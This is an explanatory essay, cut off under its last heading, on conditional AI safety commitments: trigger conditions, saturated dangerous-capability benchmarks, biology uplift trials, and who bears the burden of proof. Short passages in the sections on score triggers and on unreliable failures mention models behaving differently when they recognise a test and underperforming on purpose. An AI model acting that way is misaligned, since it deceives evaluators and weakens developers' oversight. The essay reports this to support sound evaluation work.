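# Safety commitments whose trigger conditions can no longer be cleanly tested

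## What a conditional safety commitment is

A conditional safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place by the time a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and to hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready. AI companies began publishing such promises in 2023. Most cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with making biological or chemical weapons.

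OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a conditional safety commitment. If a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI will not release it until the company has strong protections against the model's misuse and theft.

The "if" is the trigger condition. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in the field as a novice, and it measures how much more that person could do with the model than with the tools available in 2021.

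Nobody can observe that condition directly in a model, so OpenAI relies on a trigger test, an evaluation whose result is evidence of whether the condition holds. Its automated tests check how useful the model is at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for such tests in advance, which are scores that would suggest the condition holds. It can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get the model to show the dangerous behavior.

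At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board provides oversight. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) assigns the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Outside experts may advise both companies, but they don't make the decision.

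The last part is the safeguard required once the condition is met. It can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief could use them to run the model without any restrictions.

### Why companies chose this form

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained the reasoning in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He called these promises if-then commitments, a term he credited to an earlier paper. In their general form, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. In his example, a model could coach a malicious person with a college education, perhaps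 $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, to a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such coaching, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer could not do this, it should not keep the model at all.

Much of the argument for if-then commitments is that they let a developer put off expensive safeguards against determined attackers until a model warrants them. Anthropic expected its next level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Some safeguards did not even exist when companies made the promises. In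 2024, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without also refusing many harmless ones. An if-then commitment also gives a developer's security and safety teams a target to plan toward.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out that a developer has no reason to wait for a trigger when a safeguard is quick and cheap, and should adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. He reserved conditional commitments for expensive protections against very large harms, and looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

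Conditional commitments also suit people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Someone who expects them within a year and someone who never expects them can sign the same text. The first expects it to produce important safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond some testing. They don't have to agree on timing because a future test will determine when the safeguards are required. The agreement therefore depends on a test that can show whether a model has the dangerous capability. Karnofsky doubted from the start that this would always be possible, and wrote in the Carnegie primer that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out such a capability in a given model. He described the commitments as prototypes, and he did not expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

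### Origin and spread

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its original wording was loose. It required stronger safeguards if access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". By October 2024, the company had narrowed the weapons condition to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

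OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with its first Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", which graded each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below. Google DeepMind's first framework, published by mid-2024, had thresholds and a list of possible safeguards but did not specify which safeguard went with which threshold. The company would decide that case by case, so the commitment stated its conditions but only partly stated what the company would do when they were met.

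At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write policies along these lines, and four more joined later. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR (2025) had already counted twelve in March. Fewer companies have made a conditional commitment in the strict sense. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, all except those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and conditions for halting development in eight.

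Legislation increasingly refers to the policies, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades them against 65 criteria from established risk management. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. The companies still write and revise the thresholds themselves. xAI replaced its framework in June 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would extend its own.

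### The companies' level names

Anthropic and OpenAI use similar labels for different things. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, are sets of safeguards. In October 2024, the baseline for all its models was ASL-2, which included a usage policy, training against harmful answers, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 adds layered defenses against persistent attempts at misuse and protects the model weights from criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not from a state that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic had not yet defined what would require ASL-4. A later version of the policy, which METR quotes, has a higher weapons threshold, defined as substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state.

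OpenAI's High and Critical are levels of capability that trigger a commitment, whereas ASL-3 refers to the safeguards that a commitment requires. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases such a model. A Critical model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

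### The condition and the evidence for it

A capability threshold is a written description of the level of capability at which stronger safeguards are required. Whether a model has reached that level depends on what it can actually do. Test scores are evidence of this, but they can be misleading.

The gap between the condition and what can be tested is widest for weapons. Karnofsky's Carnegie primer describes an experiment that would test the condition directly. Researchers would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a particular weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run this experiment because it would mean making and releasing the weapon, so every practical test is a substitute. Researchers can set volunteers a laboratory task with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties,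 but this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the amateurs get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quicker tests. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the most common test in 2024 and is the furthest from the condition.

Such tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. A model that has memorized similar problems from its training data will look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm, where a company acts although the condition is not met. A model that the testers prompted badly, or that lacked a tool a real attacker would give it, will look less capable than it is, which can cause a missed trigger, where the company fails to act although the condition is met. OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most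 alarms are correct and the tests catch most real crossings. To guard against missed triggers, OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse and gives them the best supporting software available. It still treats the results as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the models.

An easy test can rule a capability out, by showing that the model lacks it, but cannot rule it in, by showing that the model has it. If coaching a weapon-maker requires sound knowledge of virology, a model that fails a virology exam cannot do the coaching, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Anthropic used this logic for its threshold on automated AI research. It checked whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, rather than testing for the full capability. Failing showed that a model was safely short of replacing a junior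 researcher, while passing removed that reassurance without showing that the model could do the researcher's job.

Karnofsky anticipated that as models improved, easy tests would offer neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. He proposed that developers also describe "limit evals", the hardest tests they could in principle run within a year or so, such as having a model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model might pass even that test and still lack the capability in messier real-world conditions. But developers would have no practical way left to find out, and he thought they should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability, and act accordingly.

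OpenAI reached that middle ground in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models High. Eleven days later, it still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Under the 2025 framework, if OpenAI finds Critical cyber capability, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework lists three options for the Safety Advisory Group once it has the test results: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI tightened its security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, but continued some training and evaluation.

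### Capabilities and scores as triggers

Most companies define their thresholds by describing capabilities in words, but a few have tied a commitment to a score on a named test. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, chose 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. It committed that once one of its models exceeded that score, it would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before releasing such models or developing them much further.

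xAI, the maker of the Grok models, went further in this direction and then turned back. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) gave the threshold on a virology test as "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. By December xAI (2025) had settled on two numbers as conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Neither number measures a dangerous capability. The first shows whether a safeguard is working, and the second stood in for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that MASK has almost nothing to do with that risk in its catastrophic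 form. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 has no numerical benchmark threshold at all. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The two kinds of trigger fail differently once new models all score near the top of a test. A score remains easy to check even after it stops being informative. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a benchmarking firm's archived leaderboard, the best model had a score of 90.52% on September 1, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models. Any leading model would now pass Magic's threshold, whether or not it is dangerous. This is a mild failure for Magic, because a model that passes the threshold mainly triggers more testing, but a more burdensome safeguard tied to the same score would produce repeated false alarms.

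A pass mark like xAI's can also fail the other way because, as xAI warned, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A model that was honest only on MASK would meet the criterion, and the company would miss the danger while meeting the literal terms of its commitment.

A trigger written as a capability, such as "meaningful help to a novice", describes the same danger whether or not any test can still detect it. But without a clear test, the company can't show whether the condition is met, and two people can read the same results and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the promise. OpenAI's framework already leaves the determination to "holistic judgment", with test scores as one input. Once the scores carry little information, the decision depends mainly on the judgment of people inside the company, which also bears the cost of the safeguards if they decide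 the condition is met.

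## How a test stops telling dangerous models from safe ones

A trigger test is informative to the extent that dangerous and harmless models get different results on it. Here a "dangerous" model meets the trigger condition and a "harmless" one does not, however capable it is in other ways. Statisticians measure this difference with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is dangerous after a test are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

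Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model can help a novice make a weapon. The developer tests the model on tasks that are steps toward that harm, so passing is the bad outcome. If 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 95/10, or 9.5. A pass therefore raises the odds to 9.5 to 4, a chance of about 70%. A failure lowers the chance to about 1.4%, because only 5% of dangerous models fail, compared with 90% of harmless ones.

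A year later, models have become better at biology in general, and 90% of harmless ones now pass. The questions are the same, and dangerous models still pass 95% of the time, but the likelihood ratio of a pass has fallen to 95/90, or about 1.06. A developer who starts with a 20% estimate that a model is dangerous now raises it only to 21% after a pass. A failure would still lower the estimate to 11%, but fewer than one model in ten fails.

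These percentages are invented, and developers cannot easily replace them with real ones. To measure how often dangerous models pass, they would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous. They instead rely on indirect signs that a test has become worse at telling dangerous models from safe ones. The clearest sign is that every new model scores near the top.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4.6

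The best evidence of tests losing their power in this way is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the threshold of substantially helping a state's weapons program, or that of fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It decided that the model had reached neither, but said both decisions were harder than for any earlier model.

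Cybersecurity provides the simplest example of saturation. Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic ran 37 of them. With 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved about 100%. On a single attempt it averaged 93%, compared with 79% for its predecessor Opus 4.5 and 60% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The test separated those three models well, but Opus 4.6 scores so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish it from a model that is much better at hacking.

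Anthropic concluded that its benchmarks could no longer track progress in cyber capabilities. It described all its cyber evaluations as saturated, but it used the word loosely. Opus 4.6 scored 66% on another benchmark, CyberGym, and failed to solve two of seven challenges on attacking remote servers. Anthropic's testers had also seen the model do things that the benchmarks did not capture. The company's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so none of this triggered a commitment, but the company added safeguards against misuse anyway.

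Tests of AI research also stopped telling dangerous models from safe ones. On one suite of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability to replace a junior researcher, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. Anthropic stopped relying on such tests for this capability threshold and based its decision mainly on a survey of its staff.

In biology, the consulting firm Faculty.ai helped write six tasks in which a model analyzes and modifies pathogens on a computer. Each task had a lower threshold, and a model that scored below it could not plausibly give a state program much help. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass this threshold on all six. On a separate set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, it scored 60%, compared with 14% for biologists with doctorates who had tried some of the questions. Anthropic did not know what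 score on those questions would be worrying, so it treated them only as a weak sign of progress. It had already dropped several other biology tests because Opus 4.5 had saturated them and they could not show whether a model had the dangerous capability.

A test can also fail before models reach the maximum score, because a score may fall between the cutoff for ruling a capability out and the cutoff for ruling it in. Anthropic set both cutoffs for two long virology tasks, which cover the acquisition, design and synthesis of a virus. These tasks tested the lower weapons threshold, which concerns help to people with basic technical training. A score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed. On the best of five attempts, Opus 4.6 scored 90% on the task about a SARS coronavirus and 79% on the one about influenza.

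Taken at face value, the influenza score put Opus 4.6 just inside the middle zone, while Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Sonnet 4.5 (0.89) scored above it. Yet Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, so a difference of a few points near the line evidently reflects chance as much as ability. No safeguard depended on the result this time, because Anthropic was already applying the ASL-3 protections that this threshold requires. Otherwise, a hundredth of a point would have been the difference between "ruled in" and "needs more evaluation".

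Because the automated tests were largely saturated, Anthropic relied on experts and on uplift trials, which compare people who use the model with people who do not. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours designing novel biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In another trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical errors that would make it fail, out of a possible 18. Groups using Opus 4 averaged 8.4 errors, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6.

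Those averages are hard to compare because Anthropic gave the groups different amounts of time. The Opus 4 group had two days, the Opus 4.6 group three and the Opus 4.5 group four, and the average number of errors fell as the time increased. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had also treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important signal. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory. Opus 4.6 met neither threshold, so the change did not affect its result, but a later model whose group averaged three errors would meet only the old one.

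Leaked questions also weaken a test, because harmless models pass more often when they have memorized the answers or can look them up during the test. Anthropic suspected that leaks had inflated Opus 4.6's score of 99.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic later found that one version of its system had reached 11 answers by unintended means. The system still got eight of those questions right when Anthropic reran them with the leaks blocked, so the leaks had little effect on that score. Neither test measures a dangerous capability, but Anthropic wrote that removing leaked material "is not an exact science".

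### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

On February 24, less than three weeks after that report, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its policy and explained what had gone wrong with its capability thresholds. Its models had "clearly approached" some of them, but it could not tell whether they had crossed them. It gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". The models now passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and its results were also ambiguous.

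Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). That trial is the largest published one of its kind, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund it.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a goal for each task and an inventory that included reagents they did not need, but no instructor or protocols. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA,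 producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

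So few people finished that the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result was therefore 64% likely if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% likely if they had no effect. With that likelihood ratio of roughly 0.67, a null result would lower a 20% probability that the models double the odds only to about 14%. The trial is better evidence against a tripling of the odds, which it had a 73% chance of detecting.

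A larger trial would have narrowed the interval, but it would not have settled whether Anthropic's lower weapons threshold was met. The threshold refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic training, but does not specify how much help is significant. Hong and colleagues noted that the field has no consensus on this. Even if their estimate of 1.4 were exact, people could still argue either way.

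#### Easier tasks than the real threat

The trial also exposed a gap between what models can do on a computer and what people can do with them in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of novices who answered biology questions and wrote code but did no laboratory work. Access to AI models multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test that Anthropic and other developers also use, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. Someone who saw only that study would conclude that AI greatly helps novices, even though the laboratory trial found a small effect or none.

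Hong and colleagues offered reasons for the difference. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. But the trial may understate the danger. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and a determined attacker might practice for longer or use better tools. The researchers warned against treating the result as a worst case.

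Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a substitute test is reassuring only if success on the test is necessary for success at the dangerous task. For a pass to show that a model is dangerous, success on the test must be sufficient for success at the task. The computer-based tests may well meet the first condition, but the laboratory trial is evidence that they did not meet the second for novices using the models of mid-2025.

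#### Trials slower than releases

The participants began with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the participants could use it from August 7. They could use Claude Opus 4.1 from August 18, four days before the trial ended. By the time the results came out the following February, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic said that more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes, and gave this as a reason for its uncertainty.

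The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial had found that Opus 4 greatly helped novices, there would be little reason to expect Opus 4.6 to help them less. But a finding that Opus 4 helped them little doesn't show that the same is true of Opus 4.6. A developer could avoid the problem by holding a model back until its trial ended, but this would delay each release by months.

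#### Failures that may not be real

A model can clearly fail a test and still have the ability being tested. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised their limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the units of text that they read and write. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as failures. A model may also underperform on purpose when it recognizes a test, so negative results generally deserve less trust than they seem to.

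### Whether harder tests help

Testers repeatedly replaced saturated tests with harder ones in 2026. The new tests separated models again, but often only briefly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years are saturated within months.

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack, show how quickly a test can stop telling dangerous models from safe ones. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The range still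 separated the best models, but AISI warned that ranges without defenses would soon stop doing so.

AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks had become an even weaker test. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI could still compare models on that collection only because it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate how long a task the models could handle. With the limit, the scores understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve with the models.

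AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). It had stronger security and no weakness planted for the attacker to find. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was stopped by an unrelated infrastructure fault, in 11 of 11.

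Zero Energy therefore separated two generations of models perfectly, but it was saturated for the newer generation the first time AISI used it. It did show a large advance, with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50 in computing. But a test can separate new models from old ones without separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do. The missing defenders are a more serious limitation, because OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-defended real-world systems.

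METR had a similar experience with software. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes about half the time. The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so early in 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. On March 5, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated. The suite put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. No one could have told from that result whether a commitment that took effect at 24 hours applied to the model.

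In November METR updated the measure again, adding tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are hard enough to measure further improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But a computer cannot check such work automatically, so human graders have to judge it, and people can dispute a grader's judgment but not whether a program runs.

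Harder tests are also expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's suite. Having two specialists complete each task, to measure how long it takes a person, would require 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. If the next model solves most of them, the developer has to pay for new ones.

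### Why a saturated test cannot show danger either

Once nearly every model passes a test, a pass is about as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so it is little evidence of either. People who are worried about a model sometimes cite its passes as proof of danger, arguing that if it beat virologists, it must be able to help make a weapon. People who are not worried reply that no test has shown any danger. Both arguments assume that the test still separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes a harder test, one that a harmless model would usually fail.

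The worried side is right, however, that something has changed. In the example at the start of this section, last year's model failed the test, which lowered the developer's estimate from 20% to 1.4%. This year's model passes the saturated test, which leaves the estimate at 21%, fifteen times as high as last year's. It is correct that the pass proves nothing, since it barely raised the estimate from 20%. The increase over last year comes almost entirely from losing the reassuring result that the developer used to get.

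The outcome then depends on each person's estimate before the test. The table applies the same invented pass rates to three such estimates.

| Chance of danger before the test | After failing the original test | After passing the original test | After passing the saturated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 16% | 2% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 70% | 21% |
| 60% | 8% | 93% | 61% |

A failure on the original test would have brought the skeptic at 2% and the pessimist at 60% within eight points of each other, and a pass would have made even the skeptic take the danger seriously. The saturated test leaves them 59 points apart, about as far apart as they began. Any good reason for either to revise the starting estimate, such as the general progress of models or reports of real misuse, has to come from outside the test.

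## Who must prove what when the test is inconclusive

A company whose test no longer gives a clear result still has to decide whether to add the safeguards it committed to. That decision depends on two rules that the commitment may not state. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden.

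O.J. Simpson's accusers had the burden of proof in both his criminal and civil trials, but they had to meet different standards. In 1995, prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was guilty of murder, and the jury acquitted him. The victims' families later won a civil suit against him, in which they only had to show that their claim was more likely true than not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, some legal theorists put the civil standard at anything above 50%, the criminal standard at perhaps 95%, and an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", at 75–80%.

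An AI developer needs to settle both who bears the burden of proof and how high the standard is, because moving the burden to the developer does little if the standard stays low. Take the developer whose saturated test left a 21% chance that its model was dangerous. If critics must prove that the model is more likely dangerous than not, they fail, and the developer adds no safeguards. If the developer must prove that the model is more likely safe than not, it succeeds, because the chance of safety is 79%, and it still adds no safeguards. It has to add them only if it bears the burden and must also meet a high standard, such as being 95% sure that the model is safe.

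A commitment that mentions neither rule still assigns the burden of proof. "If a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place" reads as a promise to act once someone shows that the model can do X. A saturated test can't show that, because harmless models pass it too, so the company can comply with the wording of its promise without ever adding the safeguard. Anthropic's 2024 policy closed this gap by treating a threshold as crossed if the company was "unable to make the required showing" that it had not been. Governments also argued over who bore the burden of proof when they debated Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003.

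### A chemicals law that waited for proof

American chemicals regulation is a long-running example of safeguards that apply only once danger is proven. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical posed a risk before restricting it. The agency also had to demonstrate certain risks before it could require companies to provide toxicity data, according to *Chemical Regulation*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called this a "classic Catch-22" and said that chemicals already on the market enjoyed a "presumption of innocence".

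More than 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and GAO found that the agency had since required testing for fewer than 200 of them. By 2013, EPA had banned or limited five chemicals or classes of chemicals. When it did require data, it took three to five years to finalize a rule, and companies took at least two more years to do the tests.

EPA's 1989 rule to phase out most uses of asbestos is the best-known failure, but it is weaker evidence about the burden of proof than the testing figures, which don't depend on one court case. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in 1991 because, as GAO reports, it lacked "substantial evidence". Many people blamed the cost-benefit analysis that the law required, but Rothschild (2024) uses EPA's archives to argue against this explanation. Most of the untested chemicals may be harmless, so the testing figures don't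 show that thousands of dangerous ones escaped regulation. But without the data nobody could tell, and under the law that ignorance was a reason to leave the chemicals alone.

According to GAO, the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, generally puts the burden on companies to ensure that their chemicals do not pose risks, or to identify measures for handling them safely. In the United States, a more recent dispute concerns the standard of proof. The Environmental Defense Fund's *The Toxic Substances Control Act is working* (2026) criticizes a proposal under which EPA would have to show that an unreasonable risk is "more likely than not". EPA would then have to approve a chemical if, on the evidence, the chance of such a risk was 50 percent or less. The burden of proof would not shift, but the higher standard would let more chemicals through.

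### The error-cost rule

A company can derive a standard of proof from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the trigger condition is met, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a missed trigger. If the company adds the safeguards, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it does not add them, the expected cost is *pM*. Adding them is the cheaper choice when

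*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed trigger causes a loss of 20. Safeguards are then justified when the chance of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%, so a 21% chance is enough. The expected loss is 4.2 without safeguards and 0.79 with them. If the safeguards are much more burdensome, and a false alarm causes a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33%, and a 21% chance no longer justifies them. The expected loss with safeguards is now 7.9, while the expected loss without them is still 4.2.

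Legal theorists use this formula to explain why criminal courts require such strong proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in civil cases. For dangerous capabilities, the criminal ratio is reversed because missing one is worse than a false alarm, so the formula gives a threshold far below 50%.

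In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) thinks that courts have inherited their standards of proof without much justification. He compares them with medicine, where a doctor deciding whether to operate considers how likely the patient is to be sick, how much the operation would help a sick patient, and how much it would harm a healthy one. Nobody would propose operating whenever a disease is more likely than not, regardless of the disease or the operation. Kaplow also points out that high stakes alone don't favor either side, because multiplying the harm from both kinds of error by the same number leaves the balance unchanged. To justify a low standard of proof for danger, an AI company therefore has to argue that missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm, not just that a great deal is at stake.

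*M* is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented minus their cost, so counting all the harm that a dangerous model could cause would overstate it. If a catastrophe would cause 42 units of harm, and safeguards that cost 1 unit would prevent half of it, *M* is 21 − 1, or 20. *M* is small when attackers can easily get around the safeguards, even if the danger is enormous.

#### When the test no longer affects the decision

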